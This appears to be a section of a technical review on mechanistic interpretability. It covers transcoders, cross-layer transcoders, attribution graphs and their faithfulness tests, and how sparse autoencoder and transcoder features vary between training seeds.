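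Transcoder features seem no worse than SAE features. A human judge who didn't know which method produced each feature found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. Putting a transcoder into the model also harmed its predictions no more than an equally sparse SAE did, although Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

However, the weights are confusing when read all together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. These weights are probably interference from superposition, with no effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers could read the weights when they kept only features that are active on two-digit addition. For example, features for "6 + 9" feed features for sums ending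 in 5. For most of their work, they studied one prompt at a time instead.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aₖ holds the feature activations in layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec^(k→ℓ) aₖ, for k = 1 to ℓ

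Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to shorten the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders give a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen and pass the signal along. The CLT replaces these seven with features in layer 1. For one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The per-layer graph for Copenhagen also contains a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, but the shorter CLT graph does not. If the model itself uses this chain, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

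### Matching the model exactly on one prompt

Replacing every MLP block with the CLT's reconstruction gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and a CLT with 10 million features, the original and replacement models had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. This was a hard test because the researchers had left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own tasks.

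Since half of the answers differ, the replacement model is a poor stand-in for the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and save every attention pattern and every scaling factor used in layer normalisation. Hold these fixed.
2. Replace each MLP block with the CLT's reconstruction of its output.
3. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the true output and the reconstruction, as a constant.

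This model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The third step guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. A CLT with random features would match just as well, with larger constants.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph represents the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors from the third step and the output logits. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearities left are inside the features, so the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. An edge from s to t has the value aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is a weight summed over every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

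In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. These, together with features that promote the name of any capital, activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the two routes operate in parallel.

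A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how to calculate with such a graph:

| Node | Incoming edges | As shares |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Dallas 4, error 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Say a capital | "capital" 3 | 1 |
| Say Austin | Texas 5, say a capital 3, Dallas 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Output "Austin" | Say Austin 8, error 2 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The influence of a node on the output is the product of the shares along each path, added up over all paths. Dallas has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 through Texas and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 through the shortcut, for a total of 0.48. If A is the matrix of shares, the matrix

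B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other. The shares use absolute values, so an edge that suppresses a node counts as much as one that excites it.

### Pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains, thresholds they describe as arbitrary. This pruning usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

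A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Many are near-duplicates, which the researchers group by hand into supernodes. In the Dallas example, "Texas" is a supernode. For a prompt containing the word "Digital", they merged three features that respond to the word in different contexts, because only its first letter, D, mattered for the task. Grouping is hard to avoid. When they gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so no single feature in the dictionary corresponds to simply saying "during".

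No automatic grouping method they tried was good enough. The diagram in a paper therefore depends on both the calculation and someone's judgement about which differences between features matter.

### How much of the graph is error

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the made-up graph, Dallas contributes 0.48 and "capital" contributes 0.24, so the score is 0.72. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It is 0.89 in the same graph. This score is more lenient because a node with one error among its inputs still counts as mostly explained, whereas errors along a path reduce the replacement score at every step.

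Later work uses the same scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a way for the layers to share one budget of active features.

| Source | Graphs | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | One prompt, CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same prompt, per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
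| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The rows come from different models and prompts, so they don't show steady progress. A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence is unexplained. The unexplained share can be far higher on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

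Neither score measures whether the features use the same mechanism as the model. A transcoder that predicted every MLP output perfectly would score 1 on both, even if its mechanism were different.

### Testing a graph on the original model

Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match what the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes for the Dallas prompt before running these tests. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model didn't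 use the state as an intermediate step.

Some of the other checks are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers calculate an edge from one feature's decoder vector and another's encoder vector, so when they change the first feature with attention frozen, the second is almost bound to respond as predicted. The informative results are the effects on features two or more steps away and on the output. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed too little.

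Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it. They also made the same small changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short paths than long ones.

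Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested a longer path on many prompts. They studied five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

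Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts where the models had been right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely on prompts where the models had been wrong, but multiplying random features did not. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, which blocks every path except the direct one to the output. This supports the intermediate step in the graph. The changes had almost no effect on prompts where the right article was "a", the more common one.

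These successes are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Adding attention back

Freezing the attention patterns means a graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph for this prompt shows little of interest besides an edge from "Sally" to "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had already explained more about induction heads in 2021 by studying queries and keys.

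Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this part. A head's attention score, before the model turns scores into weights, comes from multiplying the stream at the current position by the stream at an earlier one. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

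Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, bⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. For the second "Aunt", large terms come from features that direct attention to names, and in particular to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

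They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that some of the other heads had been compensating, as the backup heads in IOI do.

Sometimes the main thing to explain is which attention heads carry the features forward. Haiku uses broadly similar features at the word "banana" whether it is asked if a banana is yellow or if it is red. One set of heads carries these features forward when the colour fits, and a different set carries them when the colour doesn't fit. A graph that adds all heads together would not show this difference.

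Two distant transcoder features, however, are connected by too many routes through attention heads to list. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of the 12 heads in a layer or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, routes over six layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But an edge between SAE features runs through the MLP block's neurons again, so its strength depends on the prompt. They had tried transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers, but too much of the resulting graphs consisted of error.

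### A computed graph is still one of many

Building an unpruned attribution graph involves no search, unlike ACDC and DiscoGP, which search for a subgraph and can return different ones on different runs. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on the other features and the outputs. Two people using the same model, prompt and transcoders will get the same graph, whatever order they process the nodes in.

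The graph is only one correct account of the prompt, because the calculation is exact for any choice of features, as it is with Sachan's way of splitting an MLP block. A CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders give different graphs for the same prompt, and both match the model's output exactly. Two transcoders trained from different seeds can do the same. The search for a circuit now happens while the dictionary is being trained, when the sparsity penalty determines which of many ways to divide up the computation is used.

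In the Greater-Than task, for example, earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years up to the starting year and promote later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues used a per-layer transcoder and found features in layer 10 that respond to starting years in a certain range and promote the years after it. Their account is similar but has fewer parts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT trained on the same model. Some of the CLT's most influential features promote large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Others are active only for a narrow range of starting years.

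The three descriptions may all describe the same computation, since the CLT features could produce the right pattern together. Goodfire also chose its features from the graph for a single prompt, whose starting year was 1711, while Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 prompts. Still, someone who read only one of these analyses would get a different idea of the algorithm depending on which one they read.

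Attribution graphs also normally leave out inactive features, but a feature can matter because something keeps it off. In the OR from earlier, the ReLU is off when A and B are both 1. If a transcoder learned that ReLU as a feature, the feature would be missing from the graph, and neither A nor B would have an edge to the output, even though at least one of them must be 1 for the output to be 1. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem in Haiku, where features for a familiar name suppress features that represent being unable to answer. They found the suppressed features only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

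### The same output by another mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a substitute works in the same way as the model it replaces. This is less of a problem for an SAE, which only re-describes activations that the model computes. A transcoder does the computation itself, so it could produce the right output by a different method from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example where this happens and the correct method is known.

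The model to explain takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two ReLUs for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the inputs are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these ReLUs as its features, so at this stage it is faithful.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The model didn't change, and it treats p like any other input. But the transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

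p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

which recognises p and outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

The sparsity penalty explains why, since the faithful solution needs three active features on p and the new one needs only one. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, p · x is 3 when x = p, so the feature's activation is 1 and the reconstruction error is zero. An attribution graph for p would have perfect scores.

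The graph would still be wrong. If the first number in p changes from 1 to 0, the real model's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), but the special feature's activation drops to zero, which removes its contribution to all three outputs. According to the graph, each number affects the other two, but in the model they are independent. Olah found that such features become more likely as the product of the input's repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty increases, and internet text contains many repeated passages.

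Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the model and the transcoder respond to small changes. The Jacobian J of a layer is the table of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. At p, the model's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The special feature, with λ = 1, has ones in all nine places. Adding the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

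to the training loss would cost this feature 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing whole Jacobians is expensive, so Olah estimated the penalty by comparing the two layers' responses to changes in random directions. The special feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly off.

Olah calls this a preliminary note and gives reasons for caution. A transcoder can artificially change its Jacobian by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, which hardly reduces its sparsity. A perfect match would also be undesirable in a real model. If superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian includes small effects of those other features, which are noise that the transcoder should not copy.

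The toy example shows that unfaithful features can arise, but it doesn't show how common they are in language models. Training limits this unfaithfulness somewhat, because a transcoder has to match the real activations at every layer, not just the final output. The interventions on the Dallas features are evidence that the path there isn't wholly invented. However, they involved large groups of features, so a few memorised ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

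### Models with few weights

The same doubt applies to another way to get readable circuits, which is to train a transformer with nearly all of its weights held at zero. Each part of such a weight-sparse model has few connections, so its circuits can be small enough to read without a transcoder. This removes one source of error for researchers studying that particular model, but those who want to understand an ordinary model are again studying a substitute.

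For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x in at least two ways. The formula ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses four nonzero weights, two into the ReLUs and two out of them. The formula 2ReLU(x) − x gives the same result with only three: one into the ReLU, one out of it and one directly from x to the output. Training that favours zeros would tend to lead to the second formula, even if the ordinary model uses the first. Comparing outputs or Jacobians could not reveal the difference, because both formulas define the same function.

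A circuit can also misrepresent the sparse model it comes from. If researchers find the circuit by pruning and ablate everything else, the remaining parts may solve the task in a way that the intact model doesn't. The same problem arose with the three-edge sheaf for IOI. A small circuit makes the proposed mechanism easier to state and therefore easier to test, but the fact that a circuit is easy to understand is not evidence that the model uses it.

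## How learned features change between training runs, and circuits with them

Training an SAE or transcoder on the same model and text with a different seed produces different features. Two feature circuits can therefore differ because the searches that found them started from different sets of features. Two searches over GPT-2 small's attention heads may also return different circuits, but both choose from the same 144 heads.

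### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose that on some task a layer's activations (x, y) vary only within a plane, and x always lies between −0.75y and 0.75y. Two TopK SAEs with k = 2, trained from different seeds, learn these features:

- Dictionary P has P1 = (1, 0) and P2 = (−0.6, 0.8).
- Dictionary Q has Q1 = (−1, 0) and Q2 = (0.6, 0.8).

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. P uses feature activations of x + 0.75y and 1.25y, and Q uses 0.75y − x and 1.25y. Each uses two features, so TopK training does not favor either dictionary.

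Now suppose a later component reads the plane along the direction (0.8, 0.6). On the activation (0.5, 2), it reads 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The two dictionaries account for this reading differently:

| Feature | Activation on (0.5, 2) | Contribution to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| P2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Q2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

In the graph built from P, one feature drives the component and the other is irrelevant, while in the graph built from Q, one feature excites the component and the other partly cancels that effect. Both graphs are exact, because the contributions in each always add up to 0.8x + 0.6y. The most similar pair of features across the two dictionaries has a cosine similarity of 0.6, and researchers usually require at least 0.7 to call two features the same. By that standard the two circuits share no node, although P1 and P2 together carry the same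 information as Q1 and Q2.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a unique feature in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

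Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, they shared only 30%. The share of features without a counterpart falls slowly as more seeds are added. With nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

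Many of the unshared features look sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activate the feature. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to stray characters inside words. So a convincing label doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature.

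If each feature in a circuit had an independent 30% chance of recurring in another training run, a chain of four features would recur intact less than 1% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because the model's most important features seem to be more stable than the rest.

### Unstable features in a reproducible region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. For every feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a feature with a similar decoder vector. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of those runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because this test ignores the encoder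 and the dictionaries are smaller.

Stable features were active at 0.44% of token positions and unstable ones at 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions. A circuit whose nodes are chosen for their effect on the output should therefore contain more stable features than a random sample would. Unstable features tend to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

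The unstable features still have structure. Their decoder vectors occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and a subspace fitted to the unstable features of one run also describes those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region each time but divide it differently, as P and Q do with the plane.

One test of this idea used artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. So SAEs can disagree on individual features even when the data was built from a definite set of them.

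This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it accounts for most unstable features in GPT-2. The unstable features there have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of vectors uses) of about 0.6 times the layer's width, or around 460 in a 768-dimensional residual stream. Finding a subspace that large again in another run is much weaker evidence of shared structure than finding the same plane.

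### Sparsity, training time and crowded features

How an SAE is trained strongly affects how stable its features are. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three values of k. After a billion tokens, 64% of features recurred in all three runs with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256. Most features with k = 256 never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred.

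Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher k. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who saw the share of unstable features rise from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. The example with the plane suggests that this happens because a higher k leaves more choice of features. With k = 2, many pairs of directions reconstruct an activation equally well, while with k = 1 a feature has to point almost straight at the activations it reconstructs.

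Longer training helps, but it may not solve the problem. In one of Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee consistent features either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction error can stop improving while the decoder vectors of different seeds are still within 1.5% of the similarity expected by chance. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity.

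Lim and colleagues also asked whether one can identify the stable features without training several SAEs. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding correctly identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a feature is active. A combination of six such statistics is correct 87% of the time.

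Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A crowded region would seem to give an SAE more ways to choose its directions, as in the plane. The stable features do recur, and don't just appear to because some similar direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features are active. A stable feature and its match in another seed were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match was essentially unrelated. They checked only stable features, so the unstable ones may still come from different divisions of a shared region.

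### Transcoder features that recur often match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran a similar comparison on transcoders, the usual source of nodes for attribution graphs. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that again differed only in their seed, for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and counted the features whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a close match in the other run. They also counted "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both match those of a single neuron in the original MLP block.

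| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared, as a percentage of all features | Percentage of shared features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

At every width except the largest, most of the features that recurred were ones that reproduced neurons. In the smallest transcoder, about 94% of the features that reproduced neurons recurred, compared with about 9% of the other features.

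The other features may vary so much between runs because training changes them relatively little. In one TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of the non-neuron features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, which depend on the seed, while those of the neuron features kept almost none of their starting direction. This seems to depend on the type of transcoder, though. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features had moved far from their starting values, and a substantial number of features recurred across runs without matching a neuron.

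A circuit depends more on which features are active than on which are in the dictionary. The shared features accounted for 30% of all feature activations in the smallest transcoder and 14% in the largest. With k = 64, about 19 of the features active on a typical token are shared in the smallest transcoder and about 9 in the largest. The rest would have no close counterpart in a graph built from the other seed. If the recurring features are also the most influential, pruned graphs would share a larger fraction of their features than this. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the late layers of attribution graphs for 12 of 13 public transcoders, and a smaller share in early layers.

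### Whether matching features do the same thing

All of these studies compare features mainly by direction. But two features can point the same way and still be active on different inputs, and removing one would then have a different effect from removing the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly tests the effects of removing features in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors.

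Li removed a feature from one layer and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with the feature's match in an SAE trained from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over a set of 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a δ′ that points in the same direction as δ but is half as large has an error of exactly 0.25.

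| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass with all four other seeds, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

The controls show that these passes aren't luck. No pair passed when Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random during training, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. One pair passed in a further control, which used SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations.

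Similar directions were necessary for passing in these three settings, but not sufficient. In DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. The tests used ReLU SAEs on image models, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

To test whether a feature without a good match is spread over several features in the other dictionary, Li replaced the match with a sum of up to eight features, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting, and it almost never worked for features whose best single match was poor.

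This can happen even when the other dictionary contains the same information. In the example with the plane, both dictionaries describe the plane exactly. Removing P1 from (0.5, 2) leaves (−1.5, 2), but no fixed combination of Q1 and Q2 has the same effect as P1 on every activation. P1 always adds a horizontal vector, and its activation is x + 0.75y, which stays positive throughout the task. Q1 is the only horizontal feature in the other dictionary, and its activation follows a different formula. The changes we can make by removing features therefore depend on the dictionary, even when both dictionaries capture the same information.

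### Moving an attribution graph between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how well a circuit's edges carry over from one seed to another, using graphs between TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. A TopK SAE keeps only the features with the k highest scores, so a tiny change in the scores can alter which features are active.

Suppose features F, G and H have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, and k = 2, so only F and G are active. An intervention in the previous layer lowers G's score to 2.8. H now outranks G, so G's activation drops to 0 and H's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it wrongly predicts that G's activation falls to 2.8. Li defines a feature's margin as how far its score must move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. The paper's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes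 to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selects the top k again.

Such changes are common. When Li set one feature to zero, the selection at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of public SAEs. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted activations was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

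But the better predictions did not help explain the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement, Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model and compared the effect on the output with that of the real intervention. The margin graph's error was about twice the standard graph's, and larger than the error from predicting no effect. The features that entered the selection accounted for only about 8% of the intervention's effect. At least in this test, the list of active features changed far more than the behaviour did.

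For comparisons between seeds, Li writes the graph as

W = EJD

The columns of D are the decoder vectors of the earlier SAE, and the rows of E are the encoder vectors of the later one. J is the Jacobian of the model itself between the two layers, so it is the same whichever SAEs are used. Now suppose that every feature of seed A is a combination of features of seed B, so that D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B. Then

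W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M

and one can calculate A's graph from B's without matching any individual features.

Li tried this with six seeds on Pythia-70M, expressing each feature as a weighted sum of at most 32 features from another seed. A score of 1 means the converted graph is identical to the real one, and 0 means it is no better than an empty graph.

| Part of A's graph to reproduce | What Li used from B | Score |
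|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | At most one feature for each of A's features | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Edges between A's active features | Combinations of all features | 0.85 |
| Edges between A's active features | Combinations of active features only | 0.47 |

The score of 0.85 suggests that most of the structure in one seed's graph is also present in the other's, in a different form. Random combinations of 32 features scored less than 0.003 on the whole graph, so the freedom to combine that many features doesn't explain the score by itself.

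The drop to 0.47 is a problem for comparing attribution graphs, which normally show only active features. Some of what A's active features do corresponds to features that are inactive in B, most of them just below the activation cutoff. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth reversed 11%.

These results come from one small model and a single step between layers. The combinations also often approximated individual features poorly. About 29% of the decoder vectors and 76% of the encoder vectors never came within Li's tolerance, so some of the remaining difference between the graphs may be more than a change of description.

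### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Even with the seed held fixed, the learned features depend on how many features researchers choose for the dictionary to have. In a larger dictionary, several more specific features often replace a single feature from a smaller one, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for the names of months, while a larger one has a separate feature for each month.

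Splitting can also remove a concept from the circuit. If each month appears in a twelfth of the prompts, each of the twelve new features has only about a twelfth of the single feature's average effect. All twelve could then fall below a threshold that the single feature passes, and the circuit from the larger dictionary would have no node for months.

Larger dictionaries also tend to agree less with each other. Paulo and Belrose found this for SAEs, and in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders the number of shared features only a little more than doubled while the dictionary grew by a factor of 32. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a big enough dictionary would contain all of the model's true features. In the 2025 version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest seeing feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide up the activation space. Each category can be divided further,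 so on this view no dictionary size is final.

In a study of attribution graphs, Li expressed the features of an SAE with 2,048 features in terms of those of an SAE with 16,384. About 86% of the features that could be fitted needed two or more from the larger SAE. The figure was 88% between two SAEs of the larger size trained with different seeds. By this measure, changing the size altered the features no more than changing the seed did, so finding that a feature corresponds to several others is not by itself evidence of splitting.

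### Different nodes, same model

In each of these experiments, the model being studied has the same weights for every seed, and it computes its answers in the same way. Differences between dictionaries therefore can't show that the model has several ways of doing a task. Finding two feature circuits with no nodes in common is different from finding two separate sets of attention heads that each do the task.

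A circuit's list of nodes depends on both the model and the dictionary used to describe it. Marks and colleagues' 86-node circuit for agreement in Pythia-70M, for instance, would probably have a different number of nodes, and some different labels, if they had retrained the SAEs. Statements about a single feature depend most on the dictionary, because another dictionary may contain nothing whose removal would have the same effect. Statements about a group of features should hold up better if the group covers most of a region.

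The studies don't show how much whole circuits change. None of them found a circuit for the same task with each of several dictionaries and compared the results. Counting shared nodes would be a poor way to compare them, as P and Q show. Comparing what each circuit adds to the residual stream, and how removing it changes the output, would be more informative.

### Stable features or subspaces as nodes

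One response is to build circuits only from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues took a step toward this by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and initializing a new SAE with the 16,384 most stable ones. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had a much smaller share of unstable features. However, some of its features became less stable during that training, so less stable directions seem to help somewhat with reconstruction. If a circuit leaves them out, its error nodes have to account for whatever they contribute.

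The pooling requires several training runs, but Lim and colleagues' statistics could help find stable features with less computation. A classifier they fitted on Pythia-70M predicted which features of Pythia-160M were stable almost as well as one fitted on Pythia-160M itself. It did somewhat worse on GPT-2 small.

Another option is to change how the SAE is trained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations had almost no unstable features.

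| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAEs explain less of the variance. More fundamentally, an SAE can be stable because its penalty always leads to the same features, whether or not the model uses them. In the plane example, the activations on (0.5, 2) add up to 4.5 in dictionary P and 3.5 in Q. A dictionary made of P2 and Q2 would also reconstruct everything exactly, with a sum of only 2.5. A penalty on the sum would therefore lead every seed to that dictionary, regardless of the later component. The special feature that Olah's transcoder learned for a repeated input could recur across seeds for the same reason.

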